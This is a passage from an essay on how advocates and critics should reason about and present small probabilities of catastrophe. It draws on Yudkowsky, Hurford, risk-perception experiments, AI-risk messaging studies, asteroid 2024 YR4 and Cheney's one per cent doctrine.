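*Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* offers a more general reason to discount a speculative conclusion: there may be a good objection nobody has thought of yet. Most people reason this way about a clever conspiracy theorist whose case they can't immediately refute. A conclusion that rests on a long chain of uncertain premises is especially vulnerable, since one discovery could change several premises at once. Yudkowsky answers that surface appearances are sometimes misleading, but "most of the time they're not", so Drexler had no reason to lower his estimate without a specific objection. Neither position helps much until someone says how large the discount should be. Like Karnofsky's adjustment, it ought to depend on how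 reliable the reasoning is, and a critic who divides the advocate's figure by ten should be able to say why he didn't divide it by two or by 1,000.

### Counting the ways to succeed

As Yudkowsky complained, people can make almost any project look hopeless by listing everything that has to go right. Suppose a plan to prevent a catastrophe has five necessary steps, each with a 60% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have. The chance that all five succeed is about 8%, even though no single step looks unlikely. A critic who split the plan into ten such steps would get about 0.6%.

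This is a conjunctive estimate, because it gives the chance that every step succeeds. A disjunctive estimate gives the chance that at least one of several routes succeeds. If a second, independent route has the same 8% chance, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (0.922 × 0.922), or about 15%.

The second route helps much less if it shares steps with the first.

| Routes, each with five steps at 60% | Chance that at least one works |
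|---|---|
| One | 8% |
| Two, fully independent | 15% |
| Two that share their first four steps | 11% |
| Ten, fully independent | 55% |
| Ten that share their first four steps | 13% |

An advocate who lists ten routes to success and treats them as independent can claim better than even odds for a plan that has at most a 13% chance of working. If all ten routes depend on governments agreeing to a treaty, for example, adding an eleventh doesn't make the governments less likely to refuse.

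The probability assigned to each step should also be its chance of success *given* that the earlier steps have succeeded, which is often higher than it first appears. In Fermi's case, a critic might have added a step for persuading the army to pay attention. That looked doubtful in 1939, but it was much more likely once physicists had produced a chain reaction. If the last two of the five steps each have a 90% chance once the first three have succeeded, the plan's chance rises from 8% to 17%.

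Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay worked through a real estimate of this kind for cryonics. One of them multiplied four probabilities:

- 95% that preserving the information in the brain is enough to preserve the mind
- 80% that freezing keeps that information in a form that future technology could recover
- 30% that people develop the technology at a reasonable cost
- 20% that the company keeps the body frozen and somebody chooses to revive it

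The product is about 5%. The commenter had signed up at about $20 a month, but would have waited until they were much richer if it had cost ten times as much.

Others soon revised the estimate up and down. One person pointed out that it left out the chance that the customer would die in a way that allows good preservation. Another reader, who had looked up causes of death for his own age group, thought more than half were too sudden or destructive, which would cut the 5% to just over 2%. Somebody else listed ways to succeed that the estimate had missed, such as a second company taking over the bodies if the first one failed, which had happened once, or people in the future paying for revival even if it was expensive. A biology student thought the 80% was far too high, because he believed the mind depends partly on the states of proteins that freezing would probably disrupt. Using 1% instead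 of 80% would lower the original estimate to about one in 1,750.

The readers did not agree on a number, but they found that most of their disagreement was about proteins. The commenter also claimed only that the 5% was a lower bound on the main line of reasoning. An advocate needs only a lower bound to show that she isn't relying on a tiny probability, so she doesn't have to estimate every other route. But the bound has to survive criticism, and this one might not.

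A conjunctive estimate can be wrong by a much larger factor. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* quotes a creationist calculation that the 60,000 proteins of a living cell had one chance in 10^4,478,296 of coming together by accident. The calculation covers only the case in which the whole cell assembles at once, and leaves out natural selection working through small changes. The essay adds that an argument you are only 99% sure is sound can lower a probability by a factor of about 100 at most, however small the result it gives.

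### Reference classes and the leverage penalty

A critic could also have dismissed Szilard without discussing neutrons, by pointing out that he thought the fate of the world depended on him. Nearly everyone who thinks this is mistaken, so their success rate is a sensible place to start. If one in a million such people is right, the critic might give Szilard one chance in a million.

Yudkowsky objects to putting people in a class that no evidence can get them out of. If the critic treats every argument Szilard gives as something a deluded person would say, nothing Szilard shows him can change the estimate. Suppose instead that Szilard produces four independent findings, each thirty times as likely if he is right as if he is deluded. Together they multiply the odds by 810,000, which raises a probability of one in a million to about 45%. Szilard did something like this when he found the neutrons.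 An advocate who meets this objection can ask her critic what evidence would move her out of the class, because a critic who can't name any isn't really estimating a probability.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested including this suspicion in the calculation as a "leverage penalty", which he offered as a solution to Pascal's mugging. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of *N* others, so a person should start with a probability of roughly one in *N* that she is one of them. If a mugger promises to save a googolplex of lives (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros), she starts with odds of about a googolplex to one against his claim.

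In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines this mugger tearing open the sky to prove his powers. The listener still refuses to pay, because no human could take in enough evidence to overcome such odds. A few days later, a colleague shows her some simple equations that fit everything astronomers have observed about dark energy. She has to reject those too, because they imply that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex people, which would give everyone on Earth far too much influence.

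At the scale of real causes, ordinary evidence can overcome the penalty. On Yudkowsky's loose figure of 10^80 future centuries of life, the starting probability of being one of the few early humans on whom they all depend is about 10^-68. Overcoming that takes 226 doublings of the odds, and he thinks looking around the room provides more than enough evidence. He came to accept a version of the penalty as the best proposal he had, though he was not satisfied with it. If the mugger provides evidence that favours his story by a billion to one, its probability rises to a billion in *N*, so the expected number of lives at stake is a billion whatever *N* is. An advocate who accepted the penalty would therefore need more evidence to strengthen her case, since claiming that more future people were at stake would not help.

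Yudkowsky tests a rule by asking whether it would doom a planet in real danger. Dismissing people because they belong to the inescapable class fails this test, since everyone who noticed the danger would belong to it. But the test counts only the mistake of ignoring a real danger. A rule of funding everybody who predicts a catastrophe would pass, even though a planet that followed it might spend everything on false alarms before the real catastrophe arrived.

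### Comparing concrete alternatives

Yudkowsky also regards much of the worrying about whether one is deluded as a "wasted motion", meaning a thought that will not have helped to solve the problem if someone eventually solves it. A month spent on the mathematics might help make AI safe, but a month spent on reference classes would not.

A commenter objected that this assumes the project is worth doing, whereas people estimate a project's chances because they could do something else, including give up. The reply was that doubts usually concern one option by itself, and that they become useful when someone names another option that would help more. Telling Szilard that he may be a crackpot doesn't help him decide what to do next. It would help more to suggest that he measure the neutrons before campaigning for secrecy, or that he give the money to the malaria charity instead, since he would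 then have to compare two uses of the same money.

In *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*, published in July 2013, Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford) agreed that the far future matters most but said that nobody knew how to influence it reliably. He said he would go back to supporting GiveWell's recommended charities, except when a donation elsewhere would teach him something.

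His main evidence was the poor record of plausible guesses. Benjamin Todd had made a quiz that described eight social programmes and asked readers which had worked, and few people did well. One programme, which taught literacy to parents and children together, sounded certain to help but had no effect. GiveWell also found five errors in the spreadsheet behind a published estimate that treating intestinal worms cost $3.41 per year of healthy life gained. The corrected figure was $326.43. If researchers can be wrong by a factor of almost 100 about a treatment already in use, an advocate's estimate of 8% for an untried plan could easily be 0.08% when corrected.

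Hurford also doubted that a generous margin of safety would help. The rating agency Moody's once raised its estimated default rate for its safest securities by 50% as a precaution, but defaults turned out to be about 200 times as common as the agencies had claimed. A reader responded that whenever he divides an estimate by some number "to be safe", he asks himself why he didn't use a number ten or 100 times as large, and stops if he has no answer.

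Hurford drew the opposite lesson from Yudkowsky's about multiplying the probabilities of steps. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all succeeding, and he thought people overrate their plans because they overlook this. Both can be right, since enthusiasts who picture a single story of success tend to forget how many things it requires, and sceptics tend to forget other ways to succeed when they write out those requirements.

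He compared speculative causes to a lottery with no stated odds, in which a $2 ticket might win $100 and the chance of winning is somewhere between one in 150 and one in ten. On average, the ticket is worth between 67 cents and $10. One reader replied that lotteries are a bad bet because the seller sets the odds to make money, and another preferred the comparison to buying shares in a start-up. The objection to lotteries is fair when applied to the danger itself, since nobody sets the odds of an asteroid strike to make money, but the charity asking for donations does have an interest in getting them.

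Other readers asked whether Todd had picked programmes with surprising results, and what counted as unproven. GiveWell had once been unproven, and so had the smallpox vaccine. Hurford later said he regretted the word "unproven". He had meant causes without tight feedback, where people can't run experiments and quickly find out whether they are succeeding. He did not insist on randomised trials.

Someone at MIRI answered him with Szilard's example, arguing that in 1942, when physicists were working hard on a bomb, it would have been odd to call research on containing nuclear reactions speculative. By the time of the answer, many people were working just as hard on more capable AI. The answer also argued that if any one research group seemed unlikely to succeed, the right response was to fund several. That works only to the extent that the groups don't all share the same mistake. Mathematicians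 do get feedback from their proofs, as the answer claimed, but checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem will make any AI safer.

A more useful exchange began when a reader asked how anyone would know if MIRI were like the programmes in the quiz, plausible but useless. Another reader suggested three signs: MIRI would stop producing results while outsiders made surprising progress on the same problems, independent reviewers would keep rejecting its assumptions, or someone would prove that an AI able to rewrite itself can't have stable goals. Advocates can answer much of Hurford's complaint about feedback by offering a list like this before anyone asks. Hurford went on to run the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, so he evidently came to think some of this work was worth doing.

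### Inflated estimates

Yudkowsky designed his rules to stop people from understating probabilities, but an advocate can use the same rules to overstate them. She can present a new theory as established physics, count overlapping routes as independent, and dismiss every comparison with past failures as an inescapable reference class.

Often she only needs to be slightly hopeful at each step. In the five-step plan, the total depends heavily on what she considers a typical step.

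| Chance of each step | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 1% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |

Few people can tell whether a step has a 40% or a 60% chance in a subject with no track record, yet using the higher figure for every step multiplies the total by almost eight. An advocate whose audience ignores anything below 1% has a reason to feel that 60% is about right. Yudkowsky suspected Fermi of choosing whatever number would end the conversation, and an advocate can as easily choose one that keeps it going. Yudkowsky wrote that making things up is "no less a sin" when the invention is sceptical, which implies that hopeful inventions are sins too.

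She can make this harder for herself by writing down the steps and routes before giving any of them a number, and writing down every number before multiplying. She can ask a sceptic to look for missing steps, as the cryonics customer's readers did, and a supporter to look for missing routes, and keep both lists. One of Hurford's readers suggested that anyone who wants to reduce existential risk should first post everyday predictions on a public website until they have a reliable track record. That would show her whether the things she calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time, but not whether she can judge how likely unprecedented events are.

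When she presents the result, she can give the range along with the total and name the step she trusts least. A listener learns more from "about 8%, but 1% if I'm too hopeful about each step" than from "about 8%", and can see where to challenge the estimate. If the range runs from 8% down to one in a million, she does not have a medium probability yet. If the honest total is one in 50,000, she can report that, or she can follow the displacement argument and look for a project more likely to succeed, but she can't raise her estimates for the steps.

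## How people respond to small probabilities of disaster

Yudkowsky's first reason for not arguing from small probabilities was that listeners may ignore them, however much is at stake. He was responding to evidence from a gambling experiment. *People neglect small probability events* opens with a passage from Robin Hanson's blog post *Ignoring Small Chances*, which quotes Neugebauer's *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010).

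### The St Petersburg game

In the St Petersburg game, somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins €1 if that happens on the first toss, €2 on the second, €4 on the third, with the prize doubling for each further toss. Each possible length of the game adds 50 cents to its expected value, so without a limit on the prize it is infinite. Few people would pay more than a few euros to play. Nicholas Bernoulli, the eighteenth-century mathematician who devised the problem, suggested that people treat a run of more than five tosses as "morally impossible", meaning too unlikely to consider.

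Neugebauer tested this by limiting the prize. If people ignore long runs, a higher limit shouldn't make them offer more. In his largest survey, 361 people at Leibniz University in Hannover, mostly students, each named the most they would pay to play one version of the game.

| Highest prize | Expected value | Median offer |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | €2.63 | €1 |
| €16 | €3.00 | €2 |
| €32 | €3.50 | €3 |
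| €50 | €3.78 | €3 |
| €100 | €4.28 | €3 |
| €1,000 | €5.98 | €3 |

The median offer stopped rising once the limit reached €32, and Neugebauer concluded that people ignore probabilities smaller than one in 32. He found similar results when students bid their own money in classroom auctions. Among 232 economics students in Granada, the median bid was €1.58 with a limit of €32 and €2 with a limit of €1,024, a difference that was not statistically significant. In Hannover, 137 students made median bids of between €1.50 and €2.01 with limits of €250, €1,000 and €10,000 and with no limit.

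These results are weaker than they look. Raising the limit from €32 to €1,000 adds only about €2.50 to the expected value, and each of Neugebauer's comparisons above €32 had less than a 50% chance of detecting a small difference in offers. In the restaurant, 99 people said they would pay at least €5, but only 19 of them did when the researchers offered them the game at that price.

Hanson doubted that people generally neglect chances below 5%. He suspected that they limit how many possibilities they think about at once, which he thought was a bad sign for efforts to reduce existential risk. One of his readers thought the students didn't believe they would receive the largest prizes, even though Neugebauer had shown them a bag of money.

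The game also involves winning money, and people may treat disasters differently. Neugebauer quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought it reasonable to ignore the small chance of finding a dollar on the way to work, but not the small chance of a great disaster. If people did ignore every disaster less likely than one in 32, Yudkowsky's advice would need a higher probability threshold, because they would ignore a 1% chance of extinction just as they would a one-in-a-million chance.

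### Insurance against unlikely losses

Insurance is closer to what campaigners ask for, since people pay now to protect against a loss that will probably never happen. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes an earlier experiment in which people managed an imaginary farm and decided whether to insure it against five natural hazards. Every policy cost $500, and every hazard had an expected loss of $495.

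| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | People who insured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 (the whole farm) | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

Traditional economic theory predicts the opposite pattern, because a farmer can absorb a loss of $1,980 but not the loss of the farm. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people dislike worrying about unlikely hazards and regard insurance as an investment, so they prefer policies that are likely to pay out. Donors who think this way would prefer a charity with regular results to one working against a catastrophe that may never come. But the table shows no sharp cut-off at one in 32, since nearly half of the players insured against a 1% chance and a third against a chance of one in 500.

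People can react very differently to a small probability of loss, and an average can hide this. *Insurance for low-probability hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) reports two experiments with real money. In the first, people bid for insurance against losing $4, with the chance of loss ranging from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the expected loss was four cents. There, some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss. The second experiment kept the chance at 1% and raised the loss to $40. Bids split in the same way, and the split persisted over 50 rounds of practice.

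In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 60 bid nothing to avoid a 1% chance of losing $40, and the other 40 bid $1 each. The average bid is 40 cents, which equals the expected loss. A campaigner who looked only at the average would think her audience had weighed the risk sensibly, when most had dismissed it and the rest had bid two and a half times the expected loss.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports the same division in an experiment with larger sums and very small probabilities. Many participants would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the probability ambiguous instead of stating it exactly, fewer people refused to pay, and those willing to pay offered more.

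Advocates have an unfortunate incentive to be vague about probabilities. They might raise more money by saying that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is than by giving a careful estimate of one in 10,000, but the vaguer appeal gives critics no estimate to check.

### Seat belts and a lifetime of driving

In the 1970s few American motorists wore seat belts, despite years of advertising. Slovic and colleagues thought this was because the danger on a single trip was too small to worry anyone. They estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 over 50 years. Over that many trips, the chance of a fatal accident rises to about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury to about 33%.

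They recruited 79 people, mostly students, through an advertisement in the University of Oregon's newspaper. Half saw the risks for a single trip and the others saw the risks for a lifetime.

| | Single trip | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Expected the information to change their use of seat belts | 10% (4 of 41) | 39% |
| Favoured a law requiring seat belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

The lifetime figures appear to have been much more persuasive, but the researchers also gave each group advice. They told the first group that seat belts were "just not necessary" because the probabilities were so small, and the second that seat belts were "quite important" because the probabilities were so high. Nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the numbers and how much from the advice. The participants also only predicted their own behaviour, and Slovic and colleagues could not be sure they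 would follow through.

Even so, the experiment suggests an honest way to present some small risks. If a danger recurs every year, a campaigner can give the risk over a century instead of a year, as long as she also states what a century of protection would take. Wearing a seat belt for a lifetime takes 40,000 fastenings, so comparing the lifetime risk with the effort of one fastening would be misleading. This method doesn't help with a danger that arises only once, such as the first use of a new technology, because there are no further occasions to add up.

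Comparing a small probability with familiar risks may help people judge it where stating it over a longer period does not. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman told people how likely a chemical plant was to have a serious accident. They compared this with other risks, such as death in a car accident, to test whether people could then judge how safe different plants were. They concluded that people can judge differences between low probabilities only with fairly rich information about the context. In particular, people seem to need comparison scenarios at different points on the probability scale to get a feeling for each level of risk.

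An advocate who followed this advice would place her estimate between two risks that her listeners know. For example, she might say that a one-in-100 chance of catastrophe is about equal to an American driver's lifetime risk of a fatal accident in the 1970s. The comparison makes the number easier to grasp, but listeners may wrongly assume that her estimate rests on evidence as good as crash statistics.

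### Dismissal and alarm

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) argues that when a risk triggers strong emotions, people concentrate on how bad the outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is. Someone might be as willing to pay for protection from a one-in-a-million danger as from one a hundred times more likely. This is almost the reverse of the error Neugebauer studied, in which students seemed to ignore an outcome because it was unlikely. Sunstein's evidence includes experiments involving electric shocks and arsenic, and public reactions to abandoned hazardous waste dumps.

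Slovic and colleagues, by contrast, thought that critics of nuclear power feared accidents because they believed accidents were likely. Most people have no direct experience of a nuclear plant's safety, so they learn about it from news reports, which cover breakdowns but rarely the days when nothing goes wrong. A better estimate of the probability should calm people who overestimate it, but will do little for people who aren't thinking about the probability at all.

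People who learn about a gamble by trying it repeatedly tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are, whereas people who read a description of the odds tend to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are. One reason is that a short run of trials often contains no rare outcomes. An event with a 1% chance of occurring on each attempt has about an 82% chance of not occurring in 20 attempts. Motorists learn about accidents in this way, because each safe trip without a seat belt reinforces the habit of not wearing one.

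People can learn about human extinction only from descriptions, since nobody has experienced it. But they have also lived through thousands of days on which the world did not end, and many have outlived predictions that it would. It is hard to say whether the descriptions or this experience has more influence on how they judge the risk.

Vivid descriptions can also backfire. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1969 review of research on frightening messages, in which the psychologist Kenneth Higbee suggested that people may find severe consequences harder to believe. They may accept that neglecting their teeth will cause cavities but doubt that it will blind them. If this is true of larger dangers, an advocate who dwells on the death of everyone on Earth may make her listeners see the disaster as worse but less likely.

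So dismissal and alarm can both be common, in different people or in one person facing different dangers. Someone who ignores unlikely events will probably stop listening if the advocate concedes that the catastrophe she warns of is unlikely, as Yudkowsky feared. She needs to persuade him that it is likelier than he thinks, or show him the risk over a longer period. An alarmed listener may give generously, but he might have given the same amount if the chance of disaster had been a thousand times smaller. His support is therefore poor evidence that she has a good case, and another campaigner could win it with a more frightening story.

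### How likely extinction would have to be

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed 185 members of the public in the United States and 143 in China. They asked how likely human extinction from any cause was this century, and how high the chance would need to be for governments and society to make preventing it their highest priority.

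| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance | 5% | 15% |
| Median chance required for top priority | 30% | 40% |
| People whose required chance was above their estimate | 71% | 64% |
| People who estimated at least 1% | 74% | 76% |

About three-quarters of each group gave extinction a medium probability, so a campaigner who tries to prove that the risk is above 1% may be telling them something they already believe. But the question covered every cause of extinction, so they might still doubt that the danger she campaigns about accounts for much of the total. The 30% figure is a threshold for putting extinction above everything else, but people may support a cause without ranking it first. In the American survey, the median participant wanted to spend 11% of global income on reducing the risk, compared with the 2% they thought was being spent.

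Answers also changed with the question. When Coleman and colleagues asked the first American group about extinction by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. Another 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance. On average, they placed extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

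An experiment asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be for preventing it to become society's top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. Thinking about the city first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, presumably because it drew attention to how much worse extinction would be.

The participants next chose whether society should spend limited resources on extinction risks or on each of five current issues, such as healthcare and homelessness. They answered on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the current issue) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction risks). The average was 0.54 for those who had not considered the city and 0.64 for those who had. That difference could easily be due to chance, so although people who considered the city had accepted a lower threshold, there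 was no clear change in what they wanted society to do.

Coleman and colleagues also tried teaching people the reasoning behind the small-probability argument. In an experiment with 568 Americans, some received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which used a volcanic eruption as an example of why unlikely risks sometimes deserve priority. The training did not change how highly people prioritised preventing extinction. An earlier version of the paper, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, describes these judgements as "relatively fixed and hard to change by reason-based interventions".

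This is discouraging for anyone who expects the arithmetic to persuade the public. It is also somewhat discouraging for Yudkowsky's approach, because if people don't base their priorities on the probability, winning an argument about it may not change those priorities. But a short online exercise is a weak test of either approach. A campaigner may speak to the same people for months, and she asks them to support a specific project, which may be easier than changing how they rank society's problems.

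The small-probability argument also relies on the value of future generations, which people may not have in mind. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 78% of 183 Americans judged that human extinction would be bad. The better they expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was (r = 0.51). In further studies, people tended not to see extinction as uniquely bad, because they focused on the immediate deaths and suffering, but they did when it would prevent a utopian future. An advocate who mentions 10^52 future lives may therefore get little response unless she also gives her audience a reason to think those lives would be good.

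### Messages about AI

Two recent studies examined how people react to messages about extinction from AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some read five news headlines and their opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

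The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is a modest effect for five headlines, and nobody measured how long it lasted. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that these headlines reduced concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely throughout. This should reassure advocates who worry that talking about extinction distracts the public. But the experiments varied the subject of the headlines, not the probability of catastrophe, so they can't show which probability an advocate should argue for.

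*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on 89 people who completed the same survey before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Afterwards, the respondents' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

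Among attendees who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered them. The event seems to have persuaded newcomers that the danger was likely, which is what Yudkowsky would want a campaigner to do. But people who attend such an event are probably more open to its message than most, and Soares was measuring the effect of an event about his own book. He also had no comparison group that heard a talk conceding a low probability and emphasising the stakes. An equally good speaker might have impressed the same audience that way.

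### An experiment to compare the two appeals

None of these researchers compared small-probability and medium-probability appeals for the same cause with everything else kept the same. The seat belt experiment came closest, but the appeals it compared also gave opposite advice. The researchers also didn't test Yudkowsky's suspicion that "even a small probability is worth addressing" sounds like the defence of a weak case.

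An experiment could test both by having volunteers read a conversation between a campaigner and a sceptic. The campaigner would describe a danger, estimate its probability and give the same general reasons for concern in every version. The sceptic would answer that the risk is small. Researchers would create four versions by varying the campaigner's estimate and her reply to the sceptic, and assign each volunteer to one at random.

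| Her estimate | "I stand by my estimate, for the reasons I gave" | "Even a small probability is worth addressing" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Version A | Version B |
| 1 in 100,000 | Version C | Version D |

Both estimates should come from real experts who disagree, so the researchers don't have to deceive anyone. Each volunteer would get $10 and could keep it or give some of it to a charity that works on the danger. The volunteers would also rate the strength of the campaigner's evidence and say whether she seemed willing to change her mind.

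If people give less after reading version C than after reading version A, the smaller number itself puts them off. If they rate the evidence as weaker in version B than in version A, the reply makes her case sound worse, even though her reasons and estimate are the same. Their answers about her willingness to change her mind would show whether they took the reply as an attempt to end the debate.

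The researchers should report both the average gift and how many people give nothing. If a quarter of the readers of version A give $4 each and a tenth of the readers of version D give $10 each, both appeals raise an average of $1 per reader. A charity that only needs money could use either, but a campaign that needs votes would do better with version A.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of donors from 20% to 25%, the researchers would need about 1,100 people for each version. The total of 4,400 is smaller than the 4,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment. The researchers should also recruit enough people who already know the subject to analyse them separately, because the experts at Harvard reacted so differently from the newcomers.

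## Asteroids, terrorism, AI and uncertain sentience

A real campaign has no control group, so its outcome can't show which kind of appeal works better. But people who used small or disputed probabilities to win support left a record of where their numbers came from and what happened when someone questioned them.

### Asteroids

In 1994, the astronomers Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated in *Nature* that an asteroid or comet some two kilometres wide had about a one in 10,000 chance of hitting the Earth in the next century and killing a large part of the world's population, or about one such impact every million years. Astronomers cited estimates like this when they asked the American government for telescopes to search for dangerous asteroids.

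Advocates who warned about asteroids could show a sceptic how they estimated the probability of a collision. Craters show how often large objects struck in the past, and a count of the asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit gives a separate estimate. The number of people a collision would kill was much less certain, and a sceptic could dispute that too.

In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and in 2011 it announced that astronomers had passed that figure. The search lowered the estimated risk. Suppose asteroids account for the whole one-in-10,000 risk, and astronomers find 95% of them and establish that none of those will hit the Earth this century. The remaining risk comes from the other 5% and is about one in 200,000. Each discovery therefore weakened the case for spending more on the same search.

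A single asteroid can have much higher odds of hitting Earth. A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, big enough to severely damage one region but not to threaten humanity. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records how the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 changed as observations came in.

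| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth |
|---|---|
| Early February | 2.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The 3.1% was the highest impact probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The European Space Agency's (ESA) own estimate peaked at 2.8% on the same day. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025), the odds often rise like this before they fall sharply.

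A simplified example shows why. Suppose the asteroid could be anywhere along a line 1.27 million kilometres long when it passes, and the Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, sits on that line. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.2%. If further observations then shorten the line so that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero.

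So astronomers had neither exaggerated in early February nor made a mistake on 18 February. If 100 asteroids each have a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, about 99 will miss, though the odds for some of those will rise before they fall. For roughly one of the 100, the odds would keep rising to certainty, but people who have watched a few alarms fade may conclude that the odds always fall.

The alarm led to modest, mostly cheap action. CBS News reported that the International Asteroid Warning Network, a planetary defence collaboration, issued a memo on 29 January. NASA said the odds of impact had passed the threshold for formally notifying other American agencies and the United Nations. Astronomers booked time on the James Webb Space Telescope. According to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4*, an international advisory group could begin to consider sending a spacecraft if the chance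 of impact stayed above 1%. The chance fell, and the network ended its alert.

The observations that ruled out an impact on Earth also raised the chance of a collision with the Moon, from 0.8% to 1.7% by late February. *NASA raises the odds that an asteroid could hit the moon* reports that NASA raised its estimate from 3.8% to 4.3% after further observations with the Webb telescope in May.

### The one per cent doctrine

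For 2024 YR4, a 1% chance of impact was a reason to observe the asteroid more closely. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly went further in November 2001, when intelligence officials told him that Osama bin Laden and his deputy had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan shortly before the attacks of 11 September. If there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that it was not about "finding a preponderance of evidence". The journalist Ron Suskind describes the briefing in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* and reads the passage aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*.

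The worry had some basis. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, reviewing *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books in 2008, notes that one of the scientists had chaired Pakistan's atomic energy commission. A Libyan informant had also told the CIA that the scientist's organisation once asked Libya whether it wanted help building nuclear weapons. The true chance may have been well above 1%. But Cheney's statement was conditional, so he gave no estimate that anyone could correct, and an analyst who lowered the chance from 30% to 2% would not have changed the response.

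Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the administration did not treat every 1% threat as a certainty. It argues that the doctrine gave officials a justification for ignoring analysis they didn't want, since almost anything has a 1% chance. *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine* (Paulos, 2006) quotes Suskind as saying that the bar for evidence was so low that the word "evidence" "almost didn't apply".

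WBUR's *Behind Bush's War On Terror* (2006) reports Suskind's argument that the doctrine guided the policies that led to the invasion of Iraq. But the war is a poor test of a 1% rule. Waldron thinks that few of the officials who sincerely suspected Iraq of having weapons of mass destruction would have put the chance as low as 1%. They might have said one in three or one in five.

The government's public case made the suspicion hard to contest. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) describes how it shifted the burden of proof. During the 1990s, the United States and the UN Security Council had to find evidence of Iraqi weapons before taking further action. By late 2002, the White House said that Saddam Hussein had to show he had none. Proving that a large country has no hidden weapons is nearly impossible, especially for a government nobody trusts. After the invasion, searchers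 found no stockpiles. Cheney still defended the war, citing Iraq's past programmes and its capability, according to The Nation's *Cheney, 9/11 and the Truth about Iraq*.

#### Sunstein's criticism

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who wrote about probability neglect, criticised the doctrine in his 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios*, mainly for ignoring the downsides of the response. These include the new dangers it creates, which he calls "substitute risks".

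Suppose a nuclear bomb in a city would kill 500,000 people, and a war that removed the threat would kill 20,000. If the attack is certain, the war saves a net 480,000 lives. If the attack has a 1% chance of happening, the war prevents 5,000 deaths in expectation and causes 20,000. Treating the 1% chance as a certainty multiplies the war's estimated benefit by 100 without changing the number of people it kills.

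Sunstein also thinks nobody could follow the doctrine consistently. A rule against every course of action with a 1% chance of serious harm would forbid most things, perhaps including doing nothing. In an example from City Journal's review of *Worst-Case Scenarios*, closing America's borders because a cargo ship might be carrying a nuclear weapon could kill thousands by making the world poorer. But Sunstein says that a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths deserves as much attention as a 50% chance of 200, since both come to 100 expected deaths. He also accepts that guarding against the worst case can make sense when nobody can know the probability, provided the precaution does not risk something worse.

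Stern and Wiener want a White House office to review counterterrorism measures, as one already reviews environmental regulations. They observe that the American right tends to favour precaution against terrorism and oppose it for the environment, while the left does the reverse. The merits of a precaution shouldn't depend on which kind of danger it addresses.

#### The best defence

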